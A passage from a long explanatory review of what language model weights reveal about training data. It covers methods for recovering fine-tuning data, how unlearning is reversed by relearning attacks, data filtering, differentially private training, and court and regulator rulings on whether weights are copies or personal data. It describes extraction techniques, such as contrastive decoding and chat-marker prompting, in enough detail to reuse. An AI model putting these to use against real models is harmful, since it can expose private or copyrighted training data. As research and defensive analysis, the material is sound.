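The substitute was fairly good for the news task but much less so for the others. Part of its value comes from the fine-tuned model's labels, which a holder can get just by running the model.

SELECT also worked on Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on general text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 with random passages, 2.30 with passages chosen by SELECT, and 2.01 with the original data. Choosing the most predictable passages, without using the weight difference, gave 2.76. For the model with 1 billion weights, that simple rule gave 2.63 and SELECT gave 2.61, so the gradients added almost nothing.

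The chosen text also did not resemble the original much more closely than random text did. In the Llama tests, the measured distance from the original dataset was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random passages. A dataset can therefore be a useful substitute while revealing very little about what the original contained.

When Morris and colleagues mixed original training examples into the pool, SELECT's choices became more accurate and closer to the original data as the proportion of those examples rose. Someone who holds the weights and suspects that the developer used part of a public collection might therefore be able to narrow down which part.

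### Recovering exact details

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, come closest to recovering the records themselves. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), gives the fine-tuned model almost nothing to continue, such as "The", "In" or an empty prompt. As the model writes, CDD exaggerates the difference between its probabilities and the base model's. Each possible next token gets the score

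(1 + *β*) log *p*_fine-tuned − *β* log *p*_base,

with *β* normally set to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "cake" a probability of 5% and the base model gives it 0.5%, while both give "same" 30%. Before rescaling, "cake" now has a weight of 0.05² / 0.005 = 0.5 and "same" has 0.3² / 0.3 = 0.3, so the model will more often write "cake". To avoid nonsense, CDD ignores any token that the fine-tuned model considers less than a tenth as likely as its first choice.

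Brzozowski and colleagues used 20 of the models that Minder and colleagues had tested, each trained on documents about a set of false facts. For 16 of them, CDD's output contained enough specific names, numbers or procedures to score an average of at least 4 out of 5. The details it produced included exact drug names and vote counts. CDD beat ADL on 19 of the 20 models, and on the smaller ones it took about 17 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for ADL. CDD needs only the two models' output probabilities, not the activations that ADL requires.

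CDD also recovered a detail the developers hadn't meant to teach. Its output often mentioned a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was variously a cake researcher, a drug regulator and a specialist in Roman concrete. The name came from the language model that wrote the training documents, which had used it repeatedly. For the drug approval models, she appeared in 56% of the training documents and 48% of CDD's output. For the cake models, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the output, so how often a detail appears in the output is a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

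These models were trained on narrow sets of documents that repeat the same facts, so the results are weak evidence about whether a customer record that appears once in a varied collection could be recovered. But CDD also worked on Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on existing datasets of reasoning problems. When the researchers combined four datasets, CDD recovered the prompt format of each.

The fine-tuned model alone can reveal similar material. The markers that separate chat turns enter a model's training only after the base model is finished. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompts models with the marker that opens a user's turn and lets them continue. The output was often very close to training examples in meaning, though not in wording. In one example, the similarity was 0.97 in meaning and 0.68 in wording. This is better evidence about ordinary chat training than the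 cake models, but measuring how close the output was required the original dataset.

### Pretraining

These results concern fine-tuning, and there is very little comparable evidence for the pretraining of large base models. A holder usually has no earlier weights to subtract, and pretraining uses far more data. The original data in Morris and colleagues' tests was at most 10,000 examples of 64 tokens, or 640,000 tokens. A pretraining collection of 15 trillion tokens is more than 20 million times larger.

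No one has shown that SELECT or WARP works on a large model's pretraining data. Huang and colleagues doubt whether blending two sets of weights can stand in for a training history with several different stages. For now, the best evidence about a large model's pretraining data comes from running the model and measuring the probability it assigns to known text, as in the tests on books.

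## Whether information can be removed from weights

A developer who finds that a model has memorised a customer's address or learned something dangerous may want to remove that information while keeping the model's other knowledge and abilities. Data protection law may also require the developer to erase personal information. Changing a trained model to remove information is called unlearning. Developers can also filter the data before training, or train in a way that limits how much any one piece of data can affect the weights.

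### Hidden or removed

A model that no longer outputs a fact may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If unlearning has really removed the answer, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the answer were 1949. In symbols,

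I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers need a substitute, and testing the outputs isn't enough. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any model that passes an output test, someone could build another with identical outputs that still holds all the information in the original model. The extra information is stored in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. In a simpler example, removing an image classifier's output unit for cats stops it from ever answering "cat" but leaves its hidden layers unchanged.

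Deeb and Roger test unlearning by further training the unlearned model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asking it about the others. The facts are independent, so training on some can't teach the model the others. If the model can then answer the questions, the information was still in its weights after unlearning.

Another approach is to compare the unlearned model with reference models trained from scratch without the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train several reference models and run the same probe on every layer of each model. The unlearned model's score should match the references', which needn't be zero. A model trained without cat images may still separate cats from trucks because it was trained on dogs. A score far below the references' shows that the edit removed more than the data had contributed.

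### Unlearning after training

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. All three seemed to work at first, though one was less effective than the others. But after further training, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on facts from pretraining. That figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but most of the information had clearly been hidden rather than removed.

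However, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35% for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Tests that use fine-tuned facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Newer methods do much better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along a few directions that many texts share, and that further training easily reverses those changes. Their method instead targets less prominent directions. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each training update. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score about 25%.

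| Questions | Original model | Basic unlearning, after further training | CIR added, after further training | Both techniques added, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

The combination left about a fifth of the original advantage over guessing in cybersecurity and less than a twentieth in biology. It reduced general ability only slightly, with the score on a broad knowledge test falling from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, Xiao and colleagues' own technique lowered the basic method's scores by only one to four points.

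These are among the strongest unlearning results of 2026, but they mainly concern one kind of attempt to restore the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues leave several others to future work and warn developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports that a model treated with its method stayed close to one that had never seen the data, through a limited amount of further training.

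A more drastic option is to train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the new model learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted knowledge. Fine-tuning the old model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material worked much less well, because a few steps of further training could undo it. Presumably the old weights still held the knowledge, whereas a new model starting from random weights can learn only what appears in the outputs. Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise that starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model.

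Exact removal is possible for some much simpler models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from hand-designed features and sums over the training data, so deleting a picture mostly means subtracting its share of the sums. The result matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested. But the classifiers that used only hand-designed features were right 49% of the time on CIFAR-10. Using features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee of exact removal no longer covered the data that network had been trained on.

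Even an exact deletion can reveal what the developer deleted. Someone with the weights from before and after could pick out the deleted records with a score of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a risk for open-weight models because anyone who downloaded the old version can compare it with the new one.

### Finding information to remove and checking for remains

Interpretability can help a developer decide which part of a model to edit. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits at different depths. An edit at layer 2 damaged unrelated knowledge in other languages, while one at layer 30 left the target knowledge almost intact. When the researchers edited the layer their method selected, the logit lens gave the correct answers a probability of about 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi. This result is encouraging,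 but the logit lens can miss information that a model uses.

The same kinds of tools can check whether anything remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder on each layer of unlearned models and finds that current methods mostly stop the information from reaching the output, without erasing it from the hidden layers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) also finds that simple probes can still read the forgotten data, and that models retaining more of it are more vulnerable to known methods of reconstructing it.

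The largest check covers 398 publicly available models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked questions that pointed to an author without giving the name. When a model didn't answer with the name, they used the Jacobian lens to see whether part of it was among the ten top-ranked tokens in the middle and later layers. If *A* is the share of questions where this happened, the score is

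(*A*_unlearned − *A*_reference) / (*A*_original − *A*_reference).

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in the reference model, which never learned about the authors. If the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the reference model and 45% in the unlearned model, the score is 0.7, close to the actual median of 0.69.

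About 85% of the models scored above the reference, including many that had passed the usual tests of their outputs. Scores varied widely by method, with a median of 0 for negative preference optimisation (NPO) and 1 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. NPO was also the basis of the most durable method in *Spectral Unlearning*, so both results favour it. But the facts were about fictional authors, so the models must have learned them in specially added training, and Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that such facts may be easier to remove.

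Models with higher scores generally recovered the removed facts faster under further training. A developer can therefore use the lens to identify models likely to recover quickly, without retraining every model. The lens couldn't predict which facts would return, so someone who wants the facts themselves would learn more from retraining.

### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

Finding a supposedly removed fact in a model shows that the removal failed, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it succeeded. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Probes did poorly on RMU models, but people could still extract the information with the right prompts.

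The information may still be in a layer that the researchers didn't check, or in a form that their probe can't read. In a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, editing one layer of an image classifier made a hidden trigger fail more than 92% of the time. But earlier layers still contained the trigger, and it worked again after one to ten steps of training.

Researchers can also misread the probe. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) describes a case where a probe's accuracy fell below chance after unlearning, which can look as if the information is gone. But a yes-or-no probe that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because its user can reverse the answers.

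Using a search tool to guide unlearning makes the tool's results even less reliable. When Song and colleagues trained models to score low on their test, the scores fell, but the models recovered more of the knowledge afterwards. The training had made the information harder for that test to detect. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could also miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest.

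### Filtering the data before training

If a fact was never in the training data and the model couldn't have inferred it, no tool will find it in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering training data works by training several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after removing documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets.

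The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but not the effects of filtering.

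The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed easily guessed questions. The benchmark still measures background knowledge, not whether a model could help someone cause harm. Filtering also discards harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch nearly all hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

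Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents can avoid some of that loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and used SAEs to help label the medical tokens. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model did about as well as guessing.

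But filtering has to catch nearly everything. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. Shilov and colleagues try to make up for filtering errors by steering the unwanted knowledge into a small set of weights during training and then setting those weights to zero. Unlabelled documents on the subject tend to affect the same weights, so the method can also remove knowledge learned from some documents that a filter would miss. The method slowed general learning by 6% in a small model trained on Wikipedia. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) similarly keeps sensitive knowledge in separate modules, so a developer can offer versions of a model with different abilities.

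It is hard to say how much further training filtering can withstand, because studies measure this in different ways. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a filtered model needed 85 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how well models predicted medical research papers, and its filtered model with about a billion weights caught up after only 100,000 tokens. Adding periodic training against medical text throughout pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, still about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that reversing filtering in protein models took fairly little compute.

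These figures measure how useful the filtered weights are as a starting point for learning the subject. They don't show that the weights already contained the information, because the further training supplied it again. A developer who wants to prevent misuse cares about both, but someone whose private letter was in the training data mainly needs to know whether the letter is still recoverable.

Filtering also seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Companies' practices are hard to compare because their published descriptions of models often omit how much data they filtered, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

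### Differentially private training

Filtering works only if the developer knows what to look for. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every piece of training data, whatever it contains. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set *S* of possible trained models. The smaller *ε* and *δ* are, the less difference one unit can make.

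Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes an open-weight model with a billion weights, trained this way from the start with *ε* at most 2 and *δ* at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Let *S* be all the models that would recite a certain password. If training without the password had a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, adding one sequence with the password could multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, and add at most *δ*, or about one in nine billion.

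Differentially private training calculates the gradient for each sequence separately and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total to mask the influence a single sequence still has. This limits what the weights themselves can reveal about any one sequence, so the guarantee holds however someone examines them, including with future interpretability tools. Unlearning and low probe scores don't provide this guarantee.

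Training a model this way makes it much less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with a normally trained model of similar size and with GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma was also trained with an older recipe than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma's writing was also less factually accurate, averaging 43.2% on topics in AI, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

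VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or facts. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Some documents appeared in the training data as many as seven times, and the guarantee weakens with each copy. For seven copies, the factor of 7.4 becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is almost no limit.

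Tests of memorisation show the same difference. Google's researchers ran the usual 50-token test on VaultGemma with about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a somewhat larger model trained normally on a similar recipe. The privacy guarantee never covered repeated text, so this result doesn't break it.

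Differential privacy is a poor way to remove a subject such as medicine, because the subject appears in a huge number of sequences, but it can protect a phone number that appears once and that no filter recognises. VaultGemma's developers filtered out some personal information before training the model with differential privacy.

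## Whether weights count as a copy or as personal data

A developer who can't remove a song or a home address from a model may be held legally responsible for it. If the weights contain a copy of the song, duplicating them may infringe copyright even if nobody ever asks the model for the song. If they contain someone's address, European data protection law may apply to the weights as well as to the model's answers. Several courts and regulators have had to decide what weights contain, and they have relied on outputs, expert descriptions and legal argument rather than on analysis of the weights themselves.

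### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known authors. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and found that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

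OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the whole training collection. The court replied that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", and that it made no difference whether one called this storing, copying or reflecting patterns. The court also considered it irrelevant that the weights represent text as probabilities, since a work can count as reproduced even if people need technical aids to perceive it.

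EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that a model may learn grammar and vocabulary from lyrics under this exception, but held that retaining whole lyrics goes beyond analysis. The ruling was under appeal in mid-2026, as Lemley and Cooper note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

Some lawyers think the court went further than its evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that the evidence concerned what people could get ChatGPT to output, and that the court needed assumptions to draw conclusions about what the weights contain. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a legal blog, objects that the court treated statistical representations as fixed copies. The first objection describes the evidence correctly, but for long passages it is reasonable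 to infer that the weights contain the text. If a model writes out several verses that were not in the prompt, they probably came from its weights. The main alternative is that the chatbot searched the web and may have copied a page it retrieved.

### Melodies in Suno's models

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose models turn short text prompts into songs, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The claim covered the music but not the lyrics or the recordings. According to an account published by Conventus Law, Suno had trained its models on millions of complete recordings taken from YouTube, including all six songs. The finished models didn't contain the recordings, because Suno's encoding had discarded the fine detail. The dispute was over whether they still contained the compositions.

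GEMA gave Suno's model each song's title, lyrics and a style tag, but no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court reasoned that lyrics affect which notes fall on which syllables, but that the same words could be set to different music, so if an output contained the original melody, the melody must have come from the model. One matching output per song was enough for the court. It refused to commission an expert opinion because Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation.

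Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court held that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the probabilities stay the same. That is true, but each repetition is another chance for a coincidental match. If a model that had never trained on "Daddy Cool" produced its melody once in a million attempts, the chance of a match within 176 attempts would be about 0.02%. At once in a thousand attempts, it would be about 16%. Cooper and colleagues controlled for coincidence in books by testing titles published after the model's training, and songs released after training could serve the same purpose for music.

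Suno also argued that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The court was right to find this unpersuasive, because GEMA claimed only that the model held six songs. If the training data included a million recordings and the model had room for 0.1% of them, it could still hold a thousand.

The legal test was looser than in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over completely. An audio model discards detail by design, so the court asked what the model had taken from a song rather than how much. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also keeps only what people can hear. Suno argued that a copy needs a stable location in storage that someone can access repeatedly and without a particular context. The court considered that condition met for anyone with full access to the weights, and did not base this point on what Suno's customers could do.

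The number of attempts did matter to another of GEMA's claims in the case. The court rejected the claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who might need 176 attempts to get a song can't get it whenever they choose. GEMA won under a broader right, because Suno held the songs ready for retrieval by offering the model to the public.

The court added that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover training on protected works at all. If higher courts agree, very few developers could rely on the exception, since even differentially private training can leave often-repeated text in the weights. Suno could still appeal when Conventus Law published its account.

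### No proof of a copy in Stable Diffusion

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI had trained the model on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial, partly because it had trouble proving that the training took place in the UK, as Wilkins explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025). It kept its claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

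The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that British law on infringing articles can cover something intangible, such as a model. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point, even if only temporarily. In an earlier case about computer memory, a chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data.

The judge accepted the experts' account that diffusion models learn statistical patterns and don't store their training images. The weights were 3.44 GB, roughly 64,000 times smaller than the training collection of about 220 TB. As with Suno, this difference in size shows only that the model can't hold all of its training data. The judge also accepted that models can memorise some content, such as watermarks that appear on many images. However, Getty had offered no evidence that the model had memorised any of its copyright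 works, so she found that the weights had never contained one.

The London ruling leaves open what an English court would do if a claimant proved that a model had memorised its picture. Researchers had already extracted a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from Stable Diffusion, so at least one version had memorised at least one training picture. Taylor Wessing considers the reasoning of the London and Munich courts comparable and attributes the different outcomes to what was proved in each case. The courts may still differ in law, though, because storage was central in London, while the Munich court said it didn't need to decide whether the lyrics were stored.

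In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She considered the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a new and important question on which reasonable lawyers may differ (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court of England and Wales, 2025).

### The case before the EU Court of Justice

A ruling from the EU Court of Justice would bind courts across the Union, but the court's first case on generative AI may not answer the question. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU court four questions, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing those two as hypothetical. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones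 del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discusses the trained model itself among these hypothetical questions and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will rule on how a chatbot may reuse news articles retrieved from the web and leave open whether weights are a copy. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. This is in tension with the Munich court's view that the exception may not apply if developers can't prevent memorisation. His opinion isn't binding, and the court hasn't yet given its judgment.

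National courts and scholars will meanwhile have to work out the answer. Okoń writes in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that the prevailing view treats memorisation as reproduction. A minority, represented by Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine, disagrees because nobody can identify a specific work within the weights. Interpretability could weaken that argument. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed chosen sequences from a small language model, which comes close to identifying where those sequences were. If researchers could do the same for a song in a commercial model, the minority would need a different reason for its view.

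### What American law calls a copy

According to Mark Lemley and Feder Cooper, no American court had decided by mid-2026 whether weights can be a copy. Lemley is a law professor who has represented defendants in several of the cases they discuss, and Cooper led the studies that extracted books from open-weight models. Some authors argued that a model is a derivative work simply because it was trained on their books, but courts mostly rejected this argument, which the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called "nonsensical".

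Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. The work must be stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". A weights file on a disk is stable, so the question is whether it contains the work. The Act's wording alone can't settle this, partly because it contains a mistake. Read literally, it says that a work is fixed only if the author authorised the fixing, which would mean that no unauthorised copy could infringe, but courts have ignored that reading.

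In a 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office took the view that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, because the weights themselves are fixed. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office had no court decision to support this. The Office's view applies only where a model has retained a substantial amount of the author's own expression, and it leaves open whether a particular model has done so.

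Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can get a work out of the weights. A search with no randomness, which gives the same result every time, got nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* out of Llama 3.1 70B. They think a court would probably find a copy of the book in those weights. The same procedure produced nothing close to the original text of *Sandman Slim*, which Meta also used in training, so they see no copy of that book, at least with current methods.

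The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of random attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a decision tree that branches at every token. If the one branch in a thousand that matches a book is stored in the model, the other 999 would seem to be stored too, and the model would contain more texts than atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* if someone types it in, but nobody would say the program contains the play. Lemley and Cooper conclude that in these cases there is probably no legal copy until the text appears.

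They also explain why this may be wrong. The matching branch might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other branches has a probability of 1 in 100 million. It would be by far the most likely text, and beam search could find it every time. So a passage that looks hard to extract by random sampling may be easy to extract from the same weights by a different method.

Cooper and Grimmelmann set a lower bar. They say a model has memorised a work, and therefore contains it, if the probability of producing a near-exact copy is too high to be a coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept this as a test of memorisation but not of a legal copy. Lemley and Cooper's own test is closer to how people use models, but it makes a file's status depend on the skill of whoever searches it, while Cooper and Grimmelmann's test depends only on the probabilities, which are the same for everyone.

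### The case for separating memorisation from copyright

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing attacks for reconstructing training data don't necessarily show whether a model's weights contain a copy of it. The reasons, as Lemley and Cooper summarise them, are that weights aren't directly readable or arranged like files, and that extraction depends on the prompt and on what the researcher already knows. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may carry information about what someone saw, but a recognisable picture appears only after a separate program interprets the signals.

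Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model itself generates the text. The prompt affects whether the text comes out, but doesn't supply it. This reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*. A short prompt and a little code can't contain a whole book, so nearly all of it must have come from the weights. The objection is stronger for short or predictable passages, where a prompt can account for much of the output.

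The brain-scan comparison fits activation oracles and natural language autoencoders much better, because they are separate models from the one under study. If such a tool produced a paragraph of a novel from another model's activations, the paragraph might come from the tool's own weights, especially if the tool began as a copy of the model under study. A court would need a control, such as running the same tool on a model that had never trained on the novel. The Munich court did not need this step when it compared outputs with originals.

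Some scholars, including the law professor Oren Bracha, object that copyright protects expression that reaches people, and that focusing on physical copies misses this. On that view, a novel that stays in the weights and never appears in an output harms nobody's market, even if it is encoded exactly. Neither extraction results nor better tools for reading weights can resolve this dispute, because it is about what copyright is for.

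### Defences and destruction

In the United States, a developer would not automatically be liable if a court found that weights contain a copy. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat the copy as trivial if users can rarely extract it, as courts have done with artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film. A developer could also argue fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Two California judges accepted that defence for training language models in June 2025. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the defence for a legal search tool in September 2026 but distinguished that tool from generative AI.

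In the Suno case, the Munich court interpreted American law for itself because Suno had trained its models in the United States. It rejected fair use and distinguished the California cases on the ground that the training material there had not reappeared in the outputs. It did not decide whether weights are a copy under American law.

The US Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, which would include a model's weights if they count as infringing copies. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. The Act also covers items that people can use to make infringing copies, such as masters and moulds. A court might therefore be able to order the destruction of a model that can reproduce a novel, even if it decides that the model isn't a copy.

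Destroying a model seems disproportionate when the copied work is such a small part of the file. But nobody can delete only that part, because the same weights may serve many other purposes. Lemley and Cooper say that removing the information entirely is very difficult and may be impossible, and that attempts can damage the model's other abilities. A court that ordered unlearning instead would also have to check that it had worked. Lemley and Cooper still think courts have good fairness reasons not to destroy models.

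Treating weights as infringing copies would affect open-weight models more, because every download would create another infringing copy, while a company that keeps its weights private makes a limited number of internal copies. Lemley and Cooper think this result follows from a strict application of the law but makes little sense as policy. An order against the developer also wouldn't remove the copies that other people already hold.

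### Whether weights are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whatever its form or wording, even if it isn't an exact copy of the training data. If weights contain such information, simply storing the file counts as processing it. The holder then needs a legal basis for keeping the file, and people can ask the holder to give them access to their data or erase it.

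In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training splits text into tokens and the weights record only relationships between them, so nothing in the weights refers to a particular person. It concluded that storing a model isn't processing personal data, and that people can demand access or erasure only for the inputs and outputs of a system that uses the model. In its view, developers must still obey data protection law during training, but if they break it, others can lawfully use the finished model.

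The argument about tokens would also imply that Llama 3.1 70B does not contain *Harry Potter*, because the model holds the book only as relationships between tokens. Yet someone who has the weights can still print out the book. Similarly, if a model reliably completes someone's name with their phone number, the absence of whole words in the file does little to protect that person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024 that December. The Irish authority had asked it when an AI model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to qualify, the probability that someone could extract a person's data directly from it must be insignificant for everyone in the training data. The probability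 that queries would produce that data, whether or not the user intended it, must also be insignificant.

When estimating both probabilities, authorities must consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The phrase comes from the GDPR's introductory text, which also lists cost, time, and current and developing technology as factors to consider. The EDPB wants authorities to look at the training data, the training method, how widely the developer has released the model, and how well the model withstands known attacks. The EDPB doesn't say what probability counts as insignificant.

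Hamburg's answer would be the same for every language model, whereas the EDPB's depends on evidence about each one. The EDPB's approach fits the experiments much better, because memorisation varies widely between models and between texts. It also gives developers a reason to use differential privacy, at least for details that appear only once in the training data.

The EU Court of Justice has since made the identity of the holder more important. In September 2025, it held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data about people isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, because that depends on whether the recipient has a reasonable way to identify them. The case didn't involve AI, but the same reasoning could make a model's weights personal data for a company with the tools to extract names and addresses, but not for a hospital that runs the model behind strict filters. The French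 data protection authority took a similar position in guidance published in July 2025. It advised developers to test whether they could extract personal data from their models, and accepted that safeguards around a model can sometimes take the complete system outside the GDPR.

Other decisions have concerned training more than the resulting weights. In May 2025, for instance, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users.

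### What erasure would require

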